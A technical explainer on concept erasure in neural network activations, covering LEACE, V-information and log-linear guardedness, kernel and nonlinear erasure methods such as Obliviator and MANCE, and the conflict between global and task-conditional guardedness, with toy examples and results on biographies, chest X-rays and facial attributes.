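Suppose a dataset has four two-dimensional activations, where (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label 0. Both class means are (0, 0), so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on any convex loss. LEACE leaves all four points unchanged because, by its definition, there is nothing to erase.

Now pass the points through a layer with two ReLU units. (A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.) One unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the next layer adds the results:

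ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ + x₂|

The sum is 2 for both points labeled 1 and 0 for both points labeled 0, so a linear classifier can now separate the labels perfectly. Each MLP in a language model has thousands of units that work roughly this way, so linear guardedness at an MLP's input does not guarantee linear guardedness at its output.

### Information that a classifier can use

Mutual information measures how much an activation X reduces uncertainty about a label Z, with no limit on how anyone decodes X. For the four points it is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common labels, because each point determines its label. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell use a narrower measure called V-information, which counts only the information that predictors in a chosen family V can use:

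H_V(Z) = the lowest average of −log q(Z) that a constant prediction q can achieve

H_V(Z | X) = the lowest average of −log q(Z | X) that a predictor q in V can achieve

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

Here V is the family of log-linear models, meaning logistic regression for two labels and softmax regression for more. An edit guards Z if it brings I_V below a small threshold ε. To estimate I_V, a researcher trains a classifier on the edited vectors and subtracts its loss from the loss of the best constant guess. For the four points, I_V is zero.

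By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on X alone can increase its mutual information with Z. V-information can violate this inequality, so later layers can recover an erased concept. The two ReLU units, for example, raise the log-linear V-information of the four points from 0 bits to 1 by converting information that was already there into a form that a log-linear model can use. The inequality does hold if V is so expressive that V-information equals mutual information, but linear predictors are far from that expressive.

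### A downstream classifier with two labels

Suppose an editor erases gender from a set of biographies and then fits a linear classifier that sorts them into surgeons and nurses. Could someone who sees only the predicted professions work out the genders?

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that if no linear rule can predict gender from the erased vector, then no rule can predict it from the predicted profession. They assume that the predicted profession depends only on which side of a flat boundary the vector falls. Anyone who guesses gender from that prediction must make the same guess for all vectors on the same side, so the guess is a linear rule applied to the erased vector.

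The assumption is about which rules count as linear. In ordinary logistic regression, probabilities change gradually with distance from the boundary, whereas the guess in this argument jumps there. The proof therefore uses discretized log-linear models, which can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ (say 0.9 and 0.1), depending on the side of the boundary.

The loss of a discretized model depends only on how many points it classifies correctly, so minimizing the loss means maximizing accuracy. The four points are perfectly guarded against ordinary logistic regression, but the rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" labels three of the four correctly, so they are not guarded against discretized models. When a two-label classifier that uses this rule outputs yes, the label is always 1, and when it outputs no, the label is 1 a third of the time. Its output therefore leaks about 0.31 bits about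 the label, although the log-linear V-information of the points was zero.

This example does not contradict the theorem, because the points do not meet its condition. But LEACE guarantees only the weaker condition of equal class means, so the theorem does not cover a two-label classifier trained on LEACE-edited vectors unless someone also checks accuracy.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* gives a second result in terms of accuracy. Suppose there are as many women as men and no linear rule predicts gender with accuracy above 1/2 + ε. Then the share of women and the share of men that a linear classifier labels "surgeon" differ by at most 2ε, because with a larger difference the label would predict gender more accurately than that limit allows. The paper's bound is 4ε because it sums the differences for both labels. The bound holds even if nearly all the surgeons in the data are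 men.

The experiments match the theory for two labels. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's activations for the biographies, then trained classifiers on 15 random pairs of professions. The predicted professions revealed very little about gender. Two-label classifiers trained to reveal gender revealed somewhat more, so the erasure was imperfect on new data.

### A downstream classifier with more labels

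With four classes, the guarantee fails completely. Suppose a softmax classifier has one class for each quadrant of the plane, with the weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1), the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. If α is large, softmax gives nearly all the probability to that quadrant's class, and the same happens at the other three points. Two of the classes are predicted only for points with label 1 and the other two only for points with label 0, so the predicted class reveals the label.

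Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell extend the construction to any data in which flat boundaries through the origin divide the space into regions, each containing only one value of the erased label. The classifier needs one class per region. A region's weights are the sum of one perpendicular vector per boundary, with a plus sign if the region is on the vector's positive side and a minus sign if not. A point's score is highest for its own region, because only that region's signs all match the point's. By scaling up the weights, they can recover nearly the full bit of information about a two-valued label, even if log-linear models could recover none directly.

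They also tried this on the BERT biographies after R-LACE, training softmax classifiers with between 2 and 64 classes so that the predicted class would reveal gender. With 4 to 8 classes, they could recover gender perfectly. These classifiers did not predict professions, so the experiment shows that predicted labels can leak gender, but an ordinary profession classifier may leak much less. Such leaks may still partly explain why the gap between women and men mostly returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their 28-way profession classifier after LEACE.

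### Is a linear output layer safe?

A language model's output layer multiplies the final activation by a matrix to give one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Some earlier work on erasure assumed that this layer could not use a concept erased from the final activation, because the layer is linear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* points out that this is right about the logits, but that the model then turns the logits into probabilities and then into a word, and neither step is linear.

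After a perfect linear erasure of gender, the average logit of every token is the same for women and men, and so is the average difference between the logits for "he" and "she". The probabilities can still differ. If the four quadrant classes are tokens, each token's average logit is zero for both labels, but the most likely token always reveals the label. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so many such patterns are possible. A model that generates text also takes each chosen token as input for the next step, so gender information in one word can affect the words that follow.

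*LEACE* acknowledges in a footnote that softmax probabilities can leak the erased concept to another classifier stacked on top, and correctly adds that this setup is not linear. Text generation is also nonlinear, so a similar leak could occur there.

### Normalization, attention and MLPs

Editors of language models usually change activations well before the output layer, so several more nonlinear steps follow the edit.

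One of these steps is normalization, which rescales each activation before a block (the attention and MLP of one layer) uses it. The version in LLaMA models divides the activation by its root-mean-square size. Suppose every woman's activation is (1, 1), while half the men's are (3, 1) and the other half are (−1, 1). Both class means are (1, 1), so the activations are linearly guarded. Dividing each activation by its length changes the women's mean to (0.71, 0.71) and the men's to (0.12, 0.51), so a linear probe that could not detect gender before normalization now can.

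In an attention layer, the score that determines how much one position draws on another is a product of their two activations, with a learned matrix in between. When a position attends to itself, the score can include the term x₁x₂, which is 1 for the four-point examples labeled 1 and −1 for those labeled 0. The amount of attention then depends on a label that no linear probe could find. More generally, the average of such a product depends on the variances and covariances within each class, which can differ between classes even when the class means are equal.

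Attention also brings in information from other tokens. Erasing a word's part of speech from its own activation does not erase it from the activations of neighboring words. The activation for "the" may still indicate that a noun is coming, and attention can copy that information to the noun's position.

Concept scrubbing edits every layer in turn, so it removes any linear signal that these steps create between edits. If the MLP in block 5 computes |x₁ + x₂| and adds it to the residual stream, the class means at the input of block 6 differ, and the edit there makes them equal again. In its experiments, *LEACE* applies each edit just after normalization, so the normalization cannot undo it.

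But scrubbing does not control what happens inside a block. An MLP can respond to nonlinear information immediately and pass it on in another pattern with equal class means, which the next edit will not remove. The published algorithm makes its last edit at the input of the final block, so it does not remove any linear signal that the final block adds before the output layer.

Researchers have mostly scrubbed models after training, so the models have had no training pressure to store concepts in forms that survive the edit. Scrubbing during training could create that pressure. Belrose and colleagues suggest it as a next step, but leave open whether gradient-based training would then produce entirely nonlinear encodings of the concept that escape the scrubbing.

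### Erasure in a kernel's feature space

One response to this problem is to erase nonlinear information as well. The first attempts used kernels. A kernel computes the similarity of two vectors as if it had first converted each into a longer list of features. For vectors of two numbers, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 corresponds to six features, including x₁², x₂² and the product x₁x₂. The product separates the four points, so a linear method can find and delete that feature in the larger space.

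Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied the R-LACE game in such feature spaces. Solving the game exactly would be far too slow, because the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated each feature space with 1,024 dimensions. They also had to turn the edited features back into ordinary vectors, but an edited list of features may not correspond to any vector. For example, no vector has an x₁x₂ feature of zero while x₁ and x₂ are both 1. They therefore trained a small neural network to produce vectors whose features were as close as possible to the edited ones.

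They tested the method on the GloVe words labeled male-biased or female-biased. Before the edit, a classifier with any of their kernels predicted the label with over 99 percent accuracy. The table shows the accuracy after the edit. Chance is about 50 percent.

| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel | Same type of kernel, different settings | MLP with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
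| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| RBF (Gaussian) | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |
| Equal mix of all kernels | 49% | 49% | 97% |

Erasure worked reasonably well against the kernel it targeted but hardly at all against anything else. Changing the settings of the polynomial kernel restored accuracy to 98 percent. A polynomial classifier also reached 98 percent after erasure with the equal mix, even though the mix includes a polynomial kernel. Ravfogel and colleagues had hoped to find one feature space that contains all the gender information, but concluded that none of the kernels they tried provides it. Different kernels, or different settings of one kernel, define different features, so deleting a direction in one feature space can leave the concept readable in another.

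The edit slightly lowered the vectors' correlation with human judgments of word similarity, from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. The nonlinear kernels did no better than the linear one on the WEAT test, where the measured association between gendered names and the arts or sciences fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel.

### Making the distributions match

Linear erasure gives the classes equal means, but an edit has to give them identical distributions to block every nonlinear predictor. Two later methods aim for this by editing the activations and using a kernel to measure the remaining difference between the classes, so they don't have to convert edited features back into vectors.

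Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two classes,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) within class 1 + average k(x, x′) within class 0 − 2 × average k(x, x′) between the classes

Here k is a Gaussian kernel, which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the classes have the same distribution, points are as similar between classes as within them, and MMD is zero. For a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

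LEOPARD searches for an orthogonal projection that makes MMD as small as possible, and the editor chooses how many dimensions to keep. In the four-point example, keeping only the first coordinate erases the concept, because each label then has one point at 1 and one at −1. This removes a concept that LEACE did not detect, but it also discards half the dimensions. In general, keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the concept but also more of the other information.

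A small MMD does not guarantee that the class means are exactly equal, so LEOPARD can leave some linear information behind. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore recommend first applying an orthogonal version of LEACE, then running LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions. Because the final edit is a linear projection, the method relies on the assumption that all information about the concept, including nonlinear information, lies in a subspace that the editor can delete.

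Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, drop that assumption and train neural networks to do the editing. They measure the remaining dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which they estimate from n examples as

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

K contains the similarity between each pair of activations, L contains the similarity between each pair of labels, and H centers the matrices. HSIC is large when examples with similar activations tend to have similar labels. With a linear kernel, it is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, so setting it to zero gives linear guardedness. With a suitable nonlinear kernel, a true value of zero means that the activations and labels are statistically independent.

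This may also explain why kernel erasure failed to transfer. Akbari and colleagues point out that it prevents only linear predictors in the chosen feature space from recovering the concept. The four-point problem also occurs in that space, where a nonlinear predictor can still recover the concept.

Obliviator edits the vectors gradually, and each round has two steps:

1. Train a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted label while keeping the output dependent on the original vectors, the previous round's vectors and, if available, the labels for the task.
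2. Find features of the output that covary strongly with the wanted information and have zero covariance with the unwanted label, and use them as the vectors for the next round.

The Obliviator paper tests its method by training several kinds of nonlinear classifier on the edited vectors and reporting the accuracy of the best one. The datasets were the biographies and two sets of tweets with dialect labels. With the best earlier method, the classifier scored 12 to 14 points above chance on fine-tuned BERT activations, depending on the dataset, and 8 to 12 points above chance on activations from BERT without fine-tuning. With Obliviator, it scored close to chance in every case.

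How much task information Obliviator removed depended on the data and the model. It preserved most of the task information in the tweets when it had the task labels. On the biographies, it preserved professions better in activations from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than in BERT's. It lost more task information when the tweets were more unbalanced, with one dialect dominating the happy tweets and the other the sad ones. Akbari and colleagues argue from the DeepSeek result that the trade-off between erasure and task information reflects what a particular model has learned and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link".

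That can only be partly right, because some of the lost accuracy is due to the data. Suppose again that half the women and a tenth of the men are nurses, with as many women as men. If the edited vectors contain no information about gender, any classifier must predict "nurse" equally often for both groups. Whatever that rate is, the classifier will be wrong about at least 20 percent of people. A better model may get closer to that limit but cannot go below it.

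Researchers also cannot always put a vector edited by Obliviator back into the language model, because the output can have a different number of dimensions from the input. Obliviator suits a separate classifier that takes the edited vectors as input.

### MANCE

In July 2026, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar published the broadest comparison so far in *MANCE*. Their method keeps the original number of dimensions. It is based on the idea that real activations occupy only a small, structured part of the space, and that edits within that part do less damage.

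The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE, which makes the class means equal. It then deals with the next simplest difference between the classes by computing

ΔΣ = Σ₊ − Σ₋

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of examples with and without the concept. It deletes the two directions in which they differ most. For the four points, these are the two diagonals. Deleting only one of them would not help, because the points with one label would all land at zero and the others on either side of it. Deleting both leaves nothing in two dimensions, but the activations in these experiments had between 768 and 5,376.

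The remaining steps deal with more complicated patterns:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the current activations.
2. For each activation, calculate the direction that changes this prediction fastest.
3. Find the activation's nearest neighbors among the unedited activations, and keep only the part of that direction along which the neighbors vary.
4. Move the activation to reduce its component in the resulting direction, by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbors.

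MANCE repeats the last three steps for 60 rounds. It retrains the network every eight rounds because a new network may find another signal once the most obvious one has been removed.

Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. Thirty-nine used text, covering three concepts (gender, safety and sycophancy) at the middle layer of each of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The other 80 used celebrity photos, covering 40 attributes, each with two sets of other attributes to preserve. They trained a new nonlinear probe on the edited activations and measured leakage as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. They also set limits on how much accuracy a second probe could lose on information worth keeping, such as profession when they erased gender.

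The table shows average leakage in the text settings, in percentage points. The counts show how many settings were within half a point of chance, out of those where the method stayed within the limit. IGBP, the method from *Shielded Representations*, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves activations toward the probe's decision boundary.

| Method | Leakage, at most 1 point lost | At chance | Leakage, at most 5 points lost | At chance |
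|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| LEACE and the covariance step | 9.6 | 12 of 30 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The LEACE row matters most for linear erasure. In the middle layer of current language models, a small neural network could still predict the supposedly erased concept far better than chance, so the problem in the four-point example also occurs in real models. The covariance step removes only two more directions but cut the average leakage by about half, which means that much of what LEACE leaves behind is fairly simple.

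The results behind these averages differ widely between concepts. After LEACE and the covariance step, the remaining leakage was 14.8 points for gender and 11.5 for safety. The full method lowered these to 1.0 and 0.2. For the sycophancy labels in this dataset, only 0.3 points remained after LEACE and the covariance step, so the nonlinear steps had almost nothing left to remove.

Avitan and colleagues tested whether staying near real activations helps by running a version without that restriction, using steps of the same average size. It left between 5.7 and 10.0 points of leakage and stayed within the limits in fewer settings, so the restriction seems to matter, at least for this kind of gradient-based edit. In the photo settings, MANCE++ performed worst when the attributes to preserve were closely correlated with the erased one. It lost no more than one point of accuracy on them for 19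 of the 40 erased attributes, compared with 2 for Obliviator.

The near-zero leakage would probably be somewhat higher on fresh data, because Avitan and colleagues measured every round of each iterative method on the test examples and reported the round closest to chance. LEACE has only one result, so it did not benefit from this selection. The unrestricted version of MANCE++ did benefit but still performed much worse, so the selection cannot explain the whole improvement. The paper is also inconsistent about Obliviator, which stays within the one-point limit in all 39 text settings according to one table, but in only 13 according to another.

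The final probe was smaller than the network that guided the edits, with 128 hidden units instead of 512, and was trained for fewer steps. A larger probe trained on more examples might recover more of the concept. Avitan and colleagues describe their figures as measurements under a fixed procedure, not as a guarantee that nobody can recover the concept. Both measures come from probes, so the experiments do not show how a language model behaves when it continues from the edited activations.

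MANCE is also much slower than LEACE. It took about eight minutes to erase gender from one layer of a small model, compared with about four seconds for LEACE, and it requires a new search for neighbors for each new activation.

### Can an edit block every nonlinear predictor?

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly stop all predictors, including nonlinear ones, from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. Setting every activation to zero would block all predictors, but it would also delete everything else. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, an activation could contain an encrypted copy of the label. The activation would then fully determine the label, but an editor without the key could not find the copy in a reasonable time to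 remove it selectively.

The conjecture is unproven, and the newer methods do not refute it because they attempt something easier. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence between the activations and the label is smooth, meaning that similar activations tend to have similar labels. They need this assumption because, with a limited number of examples, a sufficiently complicated function can appear to predict a label that is unrelated to the activations. Encryption breaks the assumption by design. Avitan and colleagues test only one kind of probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

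A trained language model probably does not encrypt its concepts, and an edit inside one only has to prevent the layers after it from recovering the concept, not every possible predictor. Those layers' weights are fixed before the edit, so they may not use the information that a newly trained probe recovers. They may also use information the probe misses, since they are far larger than a probe with 128 hidden units and can draw on other tokens. If scrubbing works poorly in practice, Belrose and colleagues think the most promising alternative is to develop techniques for specific models, such as changes to how they are trained.

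## 2022–2026: Damage to concepts correlated with the erased one

Most of the failures so far left too much of a concept behind, but an edit can also delete information that the editor wanted to keep. This damage is hard to avoid when the unwanted concept is correlated with something useful, as gender is with profession in the biographies dataset. Some of the damage comes from badly chosen directions, and a better method can prevent it. The rest comes from the correlation itself, and any edit that achieves linear guardedness will cause it.

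### Why a probe picks up the wrong features

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied a case that should be easy for INLP. Some coordinates of each activation contain only information about the concept and predict it without error, while the others contain only information for the task. They proved that a probe for the concept will often use the task coordinates even though doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

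As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first coordinate of a biography's activation is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women:

- Male surgeons are at (1, 1) and female nurses at (−1, −1).
- Male nurses are at (−1, 3) and female surgeons at (1, −3).

The sign of the second coordinate gives everyone's gender. But a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap, and a boundary based on the second coordinate alone is only 1 unit from the male surgeons and female nurses. A boundary based on the sum of the two coordinates is 1.41 units from all four groups. Training therefore gives the probe weights (1, 1), so it depends on profession as much as on gender.

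The proof applies whenever the task features could separate the few points nearest to the ideal probe's boundary according to their concept labels. The correlation can fail for all the other points, as it does here for male nurses and female surgeons. Logistic regression has the same tendency because, on data that a linear rule can separate, it approaches the widest-gap boundary if trained for long enough.

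INLP now projects out the direction (1, 1). Male surgeons and female nurses both land at the origin, male nurses at (−2, 2), and female surgeons at (2, −2). After this pass, surgeons can no longer be told apart from nurses among people who fit the stereotype, but men can still be told apart from women among those who don't.

Erasure can also make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose a profession classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate, so it ignores gender. Erasure moves a male surgeon from (1, 3) to (−1, 1), and the classifier now labels him a nurse. It moves a female surgeon from (1, −3) to (2, −2), and her label stays the same.

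Kumar and colleagues state the general result as a theorem about INLP's first pass. If the probe has weight on both task and concept coordinates, the pass mixes them, and later passes cannot separate them. If all its weight is on the task coordinates, the pass damages the task and leaves the concept unchanged. The theorem assumes fixed activations, coordinates that separate into task and concept, and a probe trained to find the widest gap between classes. Real networks rarely meet these conditions, so the argument also needs experiments.

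### Erasing a concept that the classifier ignored

Kumar and colleagues designed a test in which successful erasure should not affect a task classifier. They trained the classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so it could not learn to rely on the concept. Then they froze the classifier and used INLP to erase the concept from its activations.

They used four datasets. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the concept was the presence of a negation word such as "nobody" or "never". In one set of tweets, the task was to detect a mention of another user, and the concept was the writer's gender. In another, the task was to judge sentiment, and the concept was the writer's race. In the fourth dataset, which was artificial, the task was to spot number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was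 sentence length. The activations for the first three came from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. For each dataset, they made several versions that differed in how often the task label and the concept label agreed, where 50 percent means the two are unrelated.

On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance in every version except the one with unrelated labels. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent in the correlated versions. On the artificial data, accuracy eventually fell to 50 percent in every version, and it fell faster when the labels were more strongly correlated.

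Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy starts to fall may be too late. In the artificial data with 80 percent agreement, accuracy dropped at the seventh pass. By then, the erasure had made a classifier that previously ignored sentence length depend on it. Changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These results also matter for amnesic probing, which treats a drop in performance after erasure as evidence that a model used the concept. Here, performance dropped even in classifiers that did not use it. Elazar and colleagues' random control would probably not reveal this mistake, because random directions rarely coincide with the task features that INLP deletes.

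The experiments are a harsh test of erasure in general. INLP ran for 20 passes, although removing a single well-chosen direction can be enough, and in the main results the task classifier was not retrained on the edited activations.

Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with training a network against an adversary that predicts the concept. They proved that a network that keeps part of the concept can hold the adversary to the same accuracy as a network that keeps none of it, while separating the task labels by a wider gap, so training may favor it. On MultiNLI, the adversary's accuracy stopped falling at roughly the share of examples where the task and concept labels agreed. An adversary can reach that accuracy by guessing the concept from the task label, so this result is expected if the task information survives. Linear guardedness also rules out this kind of guess, at least for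 linear predictors.

### The same damage without a probe

LEACE avoids the widest-gap problem because it uses means and covariances instead of training a probe, but it can still damage the task. For example, let W now be the task label rather than the whitening matrix, and let Z be the concept. Each is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and the two are equal 90 percent of the time. The activation is x = (W, Z).

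When Z = 1, the average of W is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the class means for the concept are (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1). The LEACE formula gives

r(x) = (W − 0.8Z, 0)

Only one number is left:

| W | Z | Share of examples | W − 0.8Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

The erasure works: when Z = 1, the edited coordinate averages 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0, and it also averages 0 when Z = −1. But the margin for W, the distance between an example and the boundary at zero, falls from 1 to 0.2 in nine cases out of ten. Without noise, the sign still gives W exactly. If the first coordinate also contained normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, LEACE would make the same edit, but the sign would then give W correctly 69 percent of the time, down from 98 percent before the edit.

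The edit also fails to hide Z from someone who knows W. Among examples with W = 1, a value of 0.2 means that Z = 1 and a value of 1.8 means that Z = −1. This is called conditional leakage, where erased information can still be read among examples with the same task label.

No other linear edit that achieves guardedness would do better, because any such edit must send (0.8, 1) to zero, which leaves only multiples of W − 0.8Z. Deleting the second coordinate and keeping W would not achieve guardedness, since W alone predicts Z 90 percent of the time and a linear probe would still beat a constant guess.

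In the surgeon example, INLP deleted the wrong direction. Here LEACE deletes the right one, and the damage comes from what guardedness requires.

### Why global and conditional guardedness conflict

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. They distinguish two ways to learn a sensitive attribute Z from an edited activation. In imputation, an observer works out the task label W and guesses Z from it. In conditional leakage, the activation reveals more about Z than W does.

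Ordinary linear guardedness requires the average activations for the two values of Z to be equal over the whole population. Task-conditional guardedness requires them to be equal among examples with W = 1 and also among those with W = 0.

The proof that they conflict takes only a few lines. (It labels the values of W and Z as 0 and 1.) Suppose a linear score has an average of g₁ when W = 1 and g₀ when W = 0, and that Z makes no difference to the average in either group. Then

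E[score | Z = z] = g₀ + P(W = 1 | Z = z) · (g₁ − g₀)

The averages for the two values of Z therefore differ by β(g₁ − g₀), where

β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If W and Z are associated, β is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ and the score has the same average for both task labels. Therefore, when the task and attribute are associated, an editor can have any two of global guardedness, conditional guardedness and a linear signal for the task, but not all three.

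Nonlinear erasure faces a similar conflict. He et al. show that if the edited activations are independent of Z but still contain information about W, they must carry information about Z once W is known. Even a perfect version of Obliviator or MANCE could not avoid this when the two labels are associated.

Conditional leakage can also occur when the concepts W and Z are unrelated. Suppose W and Z are independent coin flips and the activation records only whether they match. The activation alone reveals nothing about Z, but together with W it determines Z exactly.

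### Erasing within each task label

He and colleagues give up global guardedness and aim for the conditional kind. Their method, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, has three steps:

1. Compute the covariance between the activation and Z separately for the examples with W = 1 and those with W = 0. This gives two vectors.
2. Whiten the activations using the mean and covariance of all the examples together.
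3. Delete the component that lies in the span of the two whitened vectors, then undo the whitening.

This is ordinary LEACE applied to a label with two parts, one for each value of W, so no other affine edit that removes both covariances changes the activations less on average. It deletes at most two directions, whereas LEACE deletes one. Fitting the edit requires both labels, but applying it to new examples doesn't require knowing W, because the edit is the same for every activation.

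In the example with x = (W, Z), TC-LEACE produces (W, 0.8W). It leaves the task label intact and replaces Z with the best linear guess of Z from W. Z can still be guessed from the edited vector with 90 percent accuracy, but no better than from W alone.

### Treatment history in chest X-rays

Hospitals that collaborate on research can share vectors computed from medical images instead of the images. Vectors shared to train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, may also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. He and colleagues tested this case on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand.

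Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88 percent show a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without a tube, so β is about 0.77. The diagnosis alone predicts with an AUROC of 0.886 whether a patient has a tube.

They fitted each eraser on one group of patients, trained an attacker on another and tested it on a third. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for vectors from a model trained on chest X-rays. The attacker is the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network unless otherwise noted in the row.

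| Target | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis unknown to the attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker can still detect the tube from the LEACE vectors with an AUROC of 0.771. Yet the vectors would pass two common privacy checks. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and an attacker who does not know the diagnosis scores 0.804, which is worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

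LEACE also did most of its damage on images of patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube. These patients follow the association between the two, like the examples whose margin shrank from 1 to 0.2. The linear classifier's AUROC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614 after LEACE. For untreated pneumothoraces, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808.

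Some of this loss may be desirable, because the original classifier appears to have used the tube as a shortcut for diagnosing the pneumothorax. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 versus 0.808), so its advantage does not come only from keeping the shortcut.

The small neural network lost only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the diagnostic information was still in the vectors, in a form that linear classifiers could not use. LEACE lowers performance mainly for linear classifiers, and it also protects mainly against them. TC-LEACE does not stop nonlinear attackers either, but it reduces the linear classifier's drop in performance by 76 percent without noticeably increasing conditional leakage.

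Some of the leakage to a linear attacker comes from having too few patients, and the theorem predicts some of it. To separate the two, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same vectors given to the attacker, so that the guarantees held exactly. After LEACE, a linear attacker given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483. The difference is small but in the direction the theorem predicts.

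One earlier method made the tube easier to detect. It uses each patient's true label to subtract the average difference between patients with and without a tube from that patient's vector. With one attribute, this is the same operation as Oracle LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unedited vectors, depending on the image model. The average difference includes the effect of the pneumothorax that usually accompanies a tube, so subtracting it from the vector of a patient with a tube removes too much, and the overcorrection reveals the tube.

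The evidence for TC-LEACE comes from one hospital and one pair of labels. The data used to fit each eraser included only about 100 patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax, and in that group TC-LEACE protected slightly less well than LEACE against a linear attacker (0.651 compared with 0.608).

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To see how the effects depend on the strength of the association, He and colleagues returned to CelebA and tested 85 pairs of attributes on four image models. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the concept to erase. The size of β ranged from 0, for narrow eyes and sideburns, to 0.684, for smiling and high cheekbones.

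After LEACE, an attacker who knew the task label could recover the erased attribute with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900. A neural network that did not know the task label did at least as well on average, at 0.863 to 0.903, so these scores mostly reflect nonlinear information, which LEACE is not designed to remove, and are not strong evidence for the theorem. A linear attacker gives a better measure of the theorem's effect. On vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, it scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association.

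The damage to the task was also modest on average. They measured the loss in comparisons between images that differed in the erased attribute, where the theorem predicts most of it. For a linear classifier, this part of the loss averaged between 0.011 and 0.014 AUROC over all pairs and between 0.031 and 0.039 over the most strongly associated third of pairs. They could predict it from the unedited vectors with an average error of about 0.003, so an editor who plans to use linear classifiers can estimate this loss before erasing anything.

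TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss in the strongly associated third but made almost no difference in the middle third. When the association was weak, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, possibly because it can delete two directions instead of one. He and colleagues had decided in advance to test for an improvement across all 85 pairs, and the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Together with the X-ray results, this suggests that TC-LEACE is useful for strongly associated labels and unnecessary for most others.

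### Preserving covariance with the task

SPLINCE, the method that Holstege and colleagues developed in 2025, keeps global guardedness and tries to protect the task in another way. It adds a second condition to LEACE's:

Cov(r(X), Z) = 0

Cov(r(X), W) = Cov(X, W)

The first condition erases the concept, and the second keeps every coordinate's covariance with the task label unchanged. For a binary task, the difference between the two labels' average activations therefore stays the same. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the activations least. The conditions are incompatible when the covariances with W and with Z point along the same line, because the edit would then have to delete and preserve the same direction.

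In the running example, the two conditions completely determine the edit:

r(x) = (W − 0.8Z)/0.36 · (1, 0.8)

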